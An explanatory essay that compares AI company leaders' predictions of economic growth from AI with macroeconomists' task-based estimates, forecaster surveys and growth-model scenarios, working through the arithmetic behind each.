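# AI company leaders and macroeconomists on AI and economic growth

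## What AI company leaders predict

The leaders of several labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, expect AI either to push economic growth to rates no rich country has sustained or to bring an abundance that growth statistics will no longer describe. Most macroeconomists who have put numbers on AI expect far less. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected fourteen forecasts, and ten of them are for 1.5 percentage points or less of extra growth a year. Those ten range from 0.07 points (Daron Acemoglu of MIT) to 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs).

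### Growth rates, levels and compounding

Those forecasts do not all measure the same thing. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours plus the growth in labour productivity. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more machinery or because the same labour and machinery produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, captures only the second. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In one forecast that Cunningham lists, economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, which they translate into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity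 growth.

People more often confuse a level effect with a growth rate. A level effect is how much larger GDP is at some date than it would have been without AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek gave an example in 2023, which Cunningham summarises. Suppose AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy. Output then ends up 18 percent higher (0.3 × 0.6). If that gain arrives over ten years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade. Afterwards the economy stays 18 percent larger but grows no faster than it would have without AI. The three economists also considered a second channel, in which more productive researchers speed up innovation and permanently add one percentage point to annual growth. With ordinary productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, output rises by about a third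 in 20 years. With the one-off gain it rises by nearly 60 percent, and with both channels it nearly doubles.

Small differences in a permanent growth rate matter because growth compounds. Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
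| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 times | 8.1 times |
| 20% | 4 | 6.2 times | 15.4 times |

The same arithmetic can also convert a claim about the future size of the economy into an annual growth rate. Doubling output in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and multiplying it by ten in the same period requires 16.6 percent. The top row roughly matches the historical rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in GDP per head in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years. In the United States it has been close to 2 percent a year.

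### Amodei's numbers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the only one of the three leaders discussed here who attaches percentages to his predictions. The percentages date from his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The website AI for Less Suffering quotes a passage in which Amodei calls 20 percent annual growth in the developing world "a dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of technologies accelerated by AI. In August 2025, John Collison, interviewing Amodei in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, cited 10 percent as a figure Amodei had talked about, with no mention of poor countries.

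Three statements followed in early 2026. The first came in a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* dates to 20 January. In Chiang's transcript in *Read With Me*, Amodei predicts a world of very high GDP growth and "potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". Newspapers picked up the figures he gave a moment later, 5 or 10 percent growth alongside 10 percent unemployment. He described that combination as "not logically inconsistent" and said it had never happened before, so he was claiming only that it is possible, which is much weaker than forecasting it.

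Six days later Amodei published another essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes him as writing that he had suggested in the 2024 essay that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible". Amodei repeated the range to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in the year, again citing the 2024 essay. If he had in mind the passage on developing countries, the later claim is broader, since poor countries can grow quickly by adopting what richer ones already use, an option rich countries don't have.

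Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent was the moderate position in the Patel interview, where Patel was pressing him to be bolder. The industry's computing capacity was roughly tripling each year, but Amodei argued that the economy could not grow that fast: "we're not gonna get 300% growth". His reason was diffusion, the time that organisations take to put a technology to use. A large company that wants Anthropic's coding tool has to take it through legal review and security checks, and then its managers have to explain the purchase to people two levels below them. Patel called diffusion an excuse for models that cannot yet do the work, arguing that an AI system ought to be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read a company's entire files in minutes. Amodei replied that AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

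Amodei's account of jobs changed more than his growth figures did. In January he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some reports left out "entry-level". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for example, in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, reported that he expected AI to eliminate half of all white-collar jobs. On 5 May, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported him saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.

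The tenfold figure follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Amodei also invoked. If a machine speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 0.9, even an infinitely fast machine makes the whole only ten times faster, because the tenth done by humans becomes the bottleneck, the task that AI does not speed up and that the rest of the output depends on. But ten times the output per worker keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times the output. If lower prices only quadruple sales, six in ten jobs disappear.

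At Davos, Amodei had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about the remaining 10 percent of the work. Engineers who still do that 10 percent still have a job, he said in Chiang's transcript, but "that's not going to last forever". In May he remained partly worried, warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in unusual ways. But he now described the human share of the work as expanding rather than temporary, and he gave no new evidence for this view in the remarks that Lichtenberg reports.

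### Ten industrial revolutions

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the 20VC podcast that he sometimes quantifies artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports this remark and his view that AGI has a very good chance of arriving within five years. He repeated the comparison in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June. He said there that it makes "like a hundred X" and is probably an underestimate, and that he expects AGI in about 2030, give or take a year.

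He gave no growth rate on either occasion. Deriving one from the comparison requires assuming how fast the economy grew during the Industrial Revolution and what "10 times" multiplies. If the economy grew 1 or 2 percent a year for a century, output would have grown 2.7-fold or 7.2-fold. Those rates fit the rough single-digit range that Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* gives for the industrial age. The "10 times" can be read in at least three ways.

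| What happens in the decade after AGI | If the original rate was 1% | If it was 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The same total growth, ten times faster | 10% a year | 22% a year |
| Ten times the added output, ten times faster | 34% a year | 51% a year |
| Ten times the compounding, ten times faster | 170% a year | 624% a year |

The first row leaves out half of what Hassabis said, and it lands close to Amodei's range. The last row is the most literal reading of "a hundred X". Even on the slower assumption, it would multiply output about 21,000 times in ten years, which is hard to take as a forecast. The middle row is probably nearest to what a listener hears, and it already amounts to explosive growth, which economists usually set at 30 percent a year. The largest answer is sixty times the smallest, so we can infer little from the comparison except that Hassabis expects something enormous. He may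 also not mean GDP at all. The Industrial Revolution changed where and how long people lived, and when he spoke to Fortune in February 2026 about "radical abundance" in 10 to 15 years, his examples were cured diseases, fusion power and travel to the stars (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*).

He complained at Stanford that the economists he talks to are sceptical and ask where AI's effect on GDP is. He suggested that the old economic rules might not hold in a world without scarcity. Sam Altman has taken this idea further.

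### Abundance and the limits of GDP

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, talks about prices more than output. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that margins would fall dramatically on most goods and services, and that he was happy about it (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). At a BlackRock conference on 11 March 2026 he said that societies which had learned to manage scarcity must now learn to manage abundance. He also predicted that GDP might plummet (the reporter's word) in a "forever deflationary world", according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He gave no growth figure with these predictions.

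People can get richer while GDP in current dollars falls. Suppose the lawyers in a town write 1,000 wills a year at $500 each. AI cuts the price to $50, and the townspeople now buy 3,000. Spending on wills drops from $500,000 to $150,000, so GDP in current dollars falls. Real GDP, which statisticians calculate by removing price changes, rises because the town produces three times as many wills. Deflation alone therefore lowers only the current-dollar figure.

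If the price then falls to zero and a free chatbot writes 5,000 wills, no sale takes place and the wills drop out of GDP. Counted in wills, the townspeople are better off than ever, but measured output is lower, at least until the lawyers find other paid work. GDP can also understate the value of better quality and new products. A drug that cures a previously untreatable disease has no earlier price for statisticians to compare it with, so its value to patients can far exceed what the accounts record. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI, a research group, that for reasons like these "real GDP is not a quantity". By contrast, if a hotel-booking site cuts its margin by halving its commission and travellers book the same rooms, the travellers gain what the site loses, and the country as a whole is no richer unless the lower price brings in extra trips.

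Altman's prediction is hard to test because it fits any GDP outcome. Soaring GDP would mean AI had brought abundance, and falling GDP would mean it had made things too cheap to count. A better test would use the prices of housing and medical care, the hours people need to work for a given standard of living, or how long they live. In the remarks above, Altman gave no threshold or date for any of these.

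His own company uses the word "abundance" more modestly. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar defines it as AI that keeps getting more capable and more affordable, citing an 80 percent price cut on one model. Anyone can check that cut against a price list. But this definition covers only one input to the economy, and houses could stay expensive for a very long time even if AI is cheap.

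### Which claims could turn out wrong

| Claim | Deadline | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Before 2030 | Company accounts |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | January 2031 at the latest | Employment data, given a definition of "disrupted" |
| Altman: more cognitive capacity inside data centres than outside | Possibly late 2028 | Nothing yet, for want of an agreed unit |
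| Hassabis: AGI | 2030, give or take a year | Tests, given an agreed definition |
| Amodei: growth of 10 to 20 percent a year | None | Nothing by a set date |
| Hassabis: ten industrial revolutions | A decade from AGI | Growth data, given one of the conversions above |
| Altman: abundance and permanent deflation | None | Nothing by a set date |

The claims with firm dates are not about economic growth. The clearest of them, the revenue prediction Amodei made to Patel, could come true in an economy that grows at its usual pace. Patel put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year, so $2 trillion of AI revenue would equal 4 percent of wages. Revenue also doesn't translate directly into GDP. If a company moves a million dollars of spending from staff to AI and its output stays the same, an AI company's sales rise but GDP does not.

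Amodei has not set a deadline for his growth claim, but a reader could infer one from his other statements. He told Patel he had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and he allowed that trillions in revenue could take up to five years after that. If such systems exist by 2029 and rich countries are still growing at 2 or 3 percent in 2034, that would be strong evidence against his view.

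All three men run businesses that benefit when investors and customers expect AI to transform the economy. Quartz said Amodei's January essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade", since Anthropic updated its Claude chatbot the same day. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei gave a gentler account of jobs in May because of new evidence or because his earlier account was politically damaging. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his own industry's messaging may have "ulterior motives", such as raising money. Friar called abundance part of the economic engine of OpenAI's business.

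The leaders' self-interest makes their predictions weaker evidence, but it does not show that the predictions are false. This motive matters most when a speaker offers no calculation that others could check, and none of the growth claims here comes with one. How the leaders spend money is somewhat more informative. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic will not buy computing capacity as if its revenue will keep growing tenfold each year, because being wrong by a single year would bankrupt it. Someone who expects a very large change but is unsure when it will pay would behave this way. Critics have used self-interest to explain both Amodei's alarm in January and his reassurance in May, so it does not help readers decide which to believe.

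## How economists arrive at smaller numbers

Most of the small estimates come with a calculation, unlike the leaders' growth claims, so a reader who disagrees can change an input and see how much the result changes. Several economists start from a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. They then need to know how much of the economy AI will affect and how much money it will save there.

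### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how savings on individual tasks add up to a gain for the whole economy:

TFP gain = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10 percent, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent less labour and capital, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. With many tasks, the gain is Σ χᵢπᵢ, where χᵢ is task *i*'s share of GDP and πᵢ is the proportional cost saving on it.

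The formula leaves out what happens next, when bookkeepers move to other jobs and prices adjust. This makes little difference for small changes, because workers in a competitive economy already produce about as much value in one job as in the next, and moving a few of them adds almost nothing. The omission matters more when changes are large. If people need bookkeeping only alongside other work that has not become cheaper, they spend a smaller share of their money on it as its price falls, and each further improvement is worth less to the economy.

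### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated the share of the economy that AI would affect by multiplying two numbers. For the first, he used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked the GPT-4 model how much of the work in each of 19,265 job tasks AI could do. He kept the tasks rated above half, weighted occupations by their total wages, and found that 20 percent of US work was exposed to AI. But AI may be able to do a task and still cost too much to use. For the second number, he therefore turned to Svanberg and colleagues, who had estimated that automation would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu had no such figure for language models, so he applied this one to all the exposed work, conceding that it was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying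 20 percent by 23 percent gave an affected share of 4.6 percent.

The cost saving also comes from two numbers, the average saving on labour and labour's share of costs. Noy and Zhang found that people finished short writing jobs 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service staff worked 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by 14.4 percent.

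Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, a simple rule leads to the outcome and anyone can check it. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the cause may lie in a patient's history or in a rare condition, and there is no large collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI system then has to copy doctors, and will probably be about as good as the average one. Acemoglu classed 73 percent of the exposed work as easy and assumed that AI would save 7 percent of labour costs on the rest, half the figure from the customer service study. This gives (3.34% × 14.4%) + (1.26% × 3.7%), or about 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, but it has little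 effect on the result, which stays between 0.48 and 0.66 percent for any value from zero to 27 percent.

Higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, which he puts at 57 percent. GDP is then 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years. A larger investment boom would raise this to between 1.4 and 1.56 percent, but people would have to consume less to fund the additional investment.

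### Ten times more from the same formula

The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool updated in November 2026, shows the two groups of inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
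| Share of those that it pays to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Most of the gap comes from the first two rows. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to affect 30 percent of the economy, while Acemoglu expects 4.6 percent. Changing only the task share in Acemoglu's calculation to their 30 percent raises his result to 4.3 percent, while changing only the savings to theirs raises it to about 1 percent.

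Adhikari (2026) attributes the disagreement instead to how much AI speeds up work. Early experiments found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, whereas usage data from Anthropic's Economic Index imply 9 to 12 times. With the higher figures, AI would add 0.7 to 1.2 points a year, roughly 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Speed explains only part of that gap. Someone who works ten times as fast saves 90 percent of the labour cost, which is only 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27 percent. The rest probably comes from treating AI as worthwhile on every task it reaches, rather than on 23 percent of them, which multiplies the result by another 4.3. People also tend to use AI where it helps them most, so usage data overstate the saving on an average task.

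### The other estimates on one scale

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent, or about $7 trillion, over ten years and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make US GDP 1.5 percent higher in 2035 and 3.7 percent higher in 2075. In 2025 OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. In the table, "about" marks a conversion from the published figure.

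| Estimate | Measure | Points per year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.66% |
| Acemoglu | US GDP | about 0.1 | 0.93 to 1.16% |
| Penn Wharton | US GDP | about 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD (2024) | US TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 | about 2.5 to 6% |
| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity, most exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 | about 4 to 14% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.7 | 6.8% |
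| Goldman Sachs | Global GDP | about 0.7 | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | 1.5 | about 16% |

Goldman's global figure is about six times Acemoglu's GDP estimate, and its US figure is about 14 times that estimate. Even so, adding Goldman's 1.5 points to ordinary US growth of about 2 percent gives 3.5 percent, far below the leaders' numbers.

Goldman Sachs's economists replied to Acemoglu that their estimates differ from his because they expect AI to automate far more work and give more weight to what displaced workers go on to produce in other jobs. Part of the dispute is about timing, since Goldman estimates that AI could eventually automate about 25 percent of tasks in advanced economies, while Acemoglu's 4.6 percent is for the next ten years. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reported that when the bank added AI to its growth forecasts in October 2023, the boost to US growth was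 only 0.1 percentage points in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034.

The long-run forecast has hardly changed since. In January 2026 two Goldman analysts, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, still expected AI to raise labour productivity by 15 percent and to be able to automate 25 percent of working hours, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a shift lasting several decades. In the near term, Goldman expects world growth to be only a tenth of a percentage point higher in 2027 than in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027*, published in November. Jim Covello, an analyst at the bank, was less optimistic in Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), where he argued that the technology was not designed for the complex problems that would justify the cost.

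### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's formula covers savings on work people already do. It excludes products that do not exist yet, although Acemoglu acknowledges that new tasks and products mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet. He left them out partly because nobody can measure them in advance and partly because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data.

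Some new products may also do harm while adding to GDP. He cites an experiment in which college students valued their own access to TikTok and Instagram at an average of $53 a month but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their network, including themselves, off the platforms. He calculates that if AI added activity of this kind worth 2 percent of GDP, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP.

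He also left out faster research because he judged in 2024 that large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. That assumption now looks wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Their examples include protein research, AI tools that accelerate AI research itself, and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a proof adds almost nothing to GDP directly, and a new drug needs years of trials. So even if Acemoglu was wrong about the science, much of the economic gain from faster research could arrive after his ten-year period.

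### Is the task share out of date?

The inputs come from early models. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives some idea of what has changed since. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

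A rise like that can change whether using AI saves money. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, and an AI attempt costs $200, mostly for the time someone spends checking it. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, pays an average of $1,175 if AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time and $787 if it succeeds 41.3 percent of the time. Trying AI first would have lost the client money in 2025, but now it saves 21 percent, which is close to the saving Acemoglu assumed. On these invented prices, the figure of his that most needs revision is the share of exposed tasks on which AI is worth using, which he put at 23 percent.

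If AI were profitable to use on every exposed task, Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of 2.9 percent over ten years. Using Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent exposure figure as well would raise the gain to 8.6 percent, or about 0.8 points a year. That is 13 times Acemoglu's estimate but still far below the leaders' growth rates.

Freelance projects are also a favourable sample for AI. They are remote and self-contained, and the client can judge the finished product, so many of them are closer to easy tasks like boiling an egg than to hard ones like diagnosing a cough. Acemoglu's defence depends on this distinction. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent and to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argued that most studies look at well-defined tasks that are not typical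 of the economy, and that current models cannot pick up on social cues or connect ideas across fields. He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI".

In October he granted that the models have impressive capabilities, but he suspected that the labs were creating "distorted intelligence", which malfunctions more often as people demand more of it (*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans 2026, collects the posts). His argument about hard tasks may well be right, and the freelance scores are weak evidence against it. The 5 percent is harder to defend because it still derives from a study of computer vision.

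### Productivity so far

Economy-wide data show little effect yet. US labour productivity outside farming grew by an average of 2 percent a year in the five years to late 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent before the pandemic, according to Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025). ChatGPT was released about two years into that five-year period. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI and that AI's contribution has been small. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

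Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and demand for parts such as memory chips has pushed up prices enough to raise headline inflation. In March 2026 analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $667 billion during the year, 62 percent more than in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Goldman estimated that AI spending would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to US GDP growth, because so much of the equipment is imported. When an American company buys $1 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. By October Goldman thought that AI's boost to the US economy was close to its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

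The gains from the experiments have not appeared in the national figures. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* points out that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well, while employers may do neither. Reorganising a business around a new technology also takes time and money. Goldman's Elsie Peng found that computers lowered productivity for four years and left it flat for another four, according to Fortune (2026). If AI followed the same timetable from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its gains would begin around the end of 2030.

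This makes the current figures weak evidence for either side. Both Acemoglu and someone who predicts a boom in the 2030s would expect AI to have had almost no measurable effect by now. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that the flat period for digital technologies lasts at least 20 years, which is partly why he calls 0.66 percent an upper bound.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected in a survey, rather than a gain calculated from tasks and savings. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published it as a working paper in March 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the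 researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it, so those who did may not be typical. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, and the results changed little.

Each person gave an overall forecast of US growth and one for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. These are the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, overall and under rapid progress.

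| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, though only 14 percent to rapid progress, so they were not assuming that AI would stall. They most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to the slow and uneven spread of new technologies, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

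The economists were much less certain about growth under rapid AI progress. The median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7 percent, and the same chance that it would fall below 1 percent. The median AI expert gave a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed 9.3 percent, which is still below the 10 percent at which Amodei's range begins. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth for the next 10 to 15 years.

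The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of 2026's advances, and some of its descriptions already look dated. For example, in its slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. People answering now would presumably put the probability of rapid progress above 14 percent. But if every economist became certain of rapid progress and kept the same growth forecast for that scenario, the median forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

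Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Cunningham had argued the opposite. The conditional forecasts could change too, because respondents had never seen such systems at work.

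## What double-digit growth would require, and where the labs' economists stand

Standard growth theory allows for growth of 10 or even 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, but they point out that a modified version of a model they teach undergraduates can produce it. The dispute is about whether the assumptions of such models will hold in the real economy.

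### Machines that replace workers

A shortage of workers normally limits the returns to investment. A bakery with four bakers gains a lot from a second oven, less from a third and almost nothing from a tenth, because nobody is free to use it. Epoch AI, in *Explosive Growth from AI*, argues that labour is probably the only key input that cannot easily grow in line with the economy. If machines can also do the bakers' work, every new oven can be staffed, and doubling the machines doubles the bread.

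In a fully automated economy of this kind, the growth rate is

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Full automation removes the labour shortage, but it does not guarantee fast growth. Suppose people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. If producing $1 of output a year takes $3.50 of capital, a plausible ratio for today's economy, growth is only about 2 percent. If AI and robots become so cheap that $1 of capital produces $1 of output a year, growth rises to 20 percent. But if those machines are mostly chips that lose a fifth of their value each year, growth falls to 5 percent.

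Growth can also keep accelerating if AI does research. More AI systems doing research produce more ideas, which make all the machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more of these AI systems. Most arguments for explosive growth rely on this loop.

### One slow task

Suppose a surveying firm has ten building inspectors and ten report writers. Each report takes an hour of inspection and an hour of writing, so the firm finishes ten an hour. AI then makes writing a hundred times faster. The writers could now produce 1,000 reports an hour, but the inspectors can still visit only ten buildings, so the firm finishes ten reports, as before. If nearly all the writers retrain as inspectors, it finishes 19.8. A hundredfold improvement in half the work can therefore leave output unchanged or nearly double it, depending on whether people can change jobs.

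The firm needs inspection and writing in fixed proportions. An economy can adjust more, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, people use about 5 percent more of it relative to the others. Whenever σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the slow tasks, so they matter increasingly for growth.

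The exact value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters a great deal. If half the economy's tasks become free and the people who did them do not move to other tasks, output is multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity σ | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.606 | 190% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation by Stanford economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The second row gives the same figure. Anthropic's economists use 0.5, and the default setting in a growth model from Epoch AI works out at 0.606. People who fully agree about AI's future capabilities can therefore disagree tenfold about its effect on GDP.

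Jones has argued for years that slow tasks, which he calls weak links, restrain growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, shows that weak links can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so the benefit of automating a task grows over time. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates almost every weak link, but he expects this to take decades.

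*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a critique of the work with Tonetti, objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. This is a fair explanation of why the model doesn't persuade optimists, but the objection would be stronger if it identified which part AI makes obsolete. The most likely candidate is the assumption that some tasks will stay slow for a long time.

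### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Anthropic's institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), whose model covers nearly the whole range of opinion. The model multiplies three inputs: the share of work tasks that AI affects, the share of cases in which people use AI for those tasks, and the productivity gain each time they do. The gain is expressed as a natural logarithm, so 0.30 means 35 percent more productive and 0.80 means more than twice as productive.

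| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How widely people use AI on them | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per use | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The three multiplied | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
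| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the product by labour's 60 percent share of income, as in Hulten's formula, gives roughly the TFP gain. GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the country ends up with 56 percent more capital than it would have had without AI. This part of the result is sensitive to how easily the economy can supply more capital, with the extreme GDP gain ranging from 21 to 43 percent.

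The five economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none of them can be ruled out today. They estimate that, as of mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it in about 10 percent of cases, which makes the product 0.004 to 0.006. By 2030, it would have to triple to reach the modest scenario and rise nearly fortyfold to reach the extreme one.

The 15 percent growth rate also applies to only a single year. The economists assume that AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves, and in the extreme scenario the product of the two doubles during 2029, from about 0.12 to 0.24. They stop at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. Without robots, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. If the same curves continue past 2030, the yearly increase in the product peaks in 2030 and halves within about five years.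 On these assumptions, double-digit growth would raise GDP to a much higher level and then fade.

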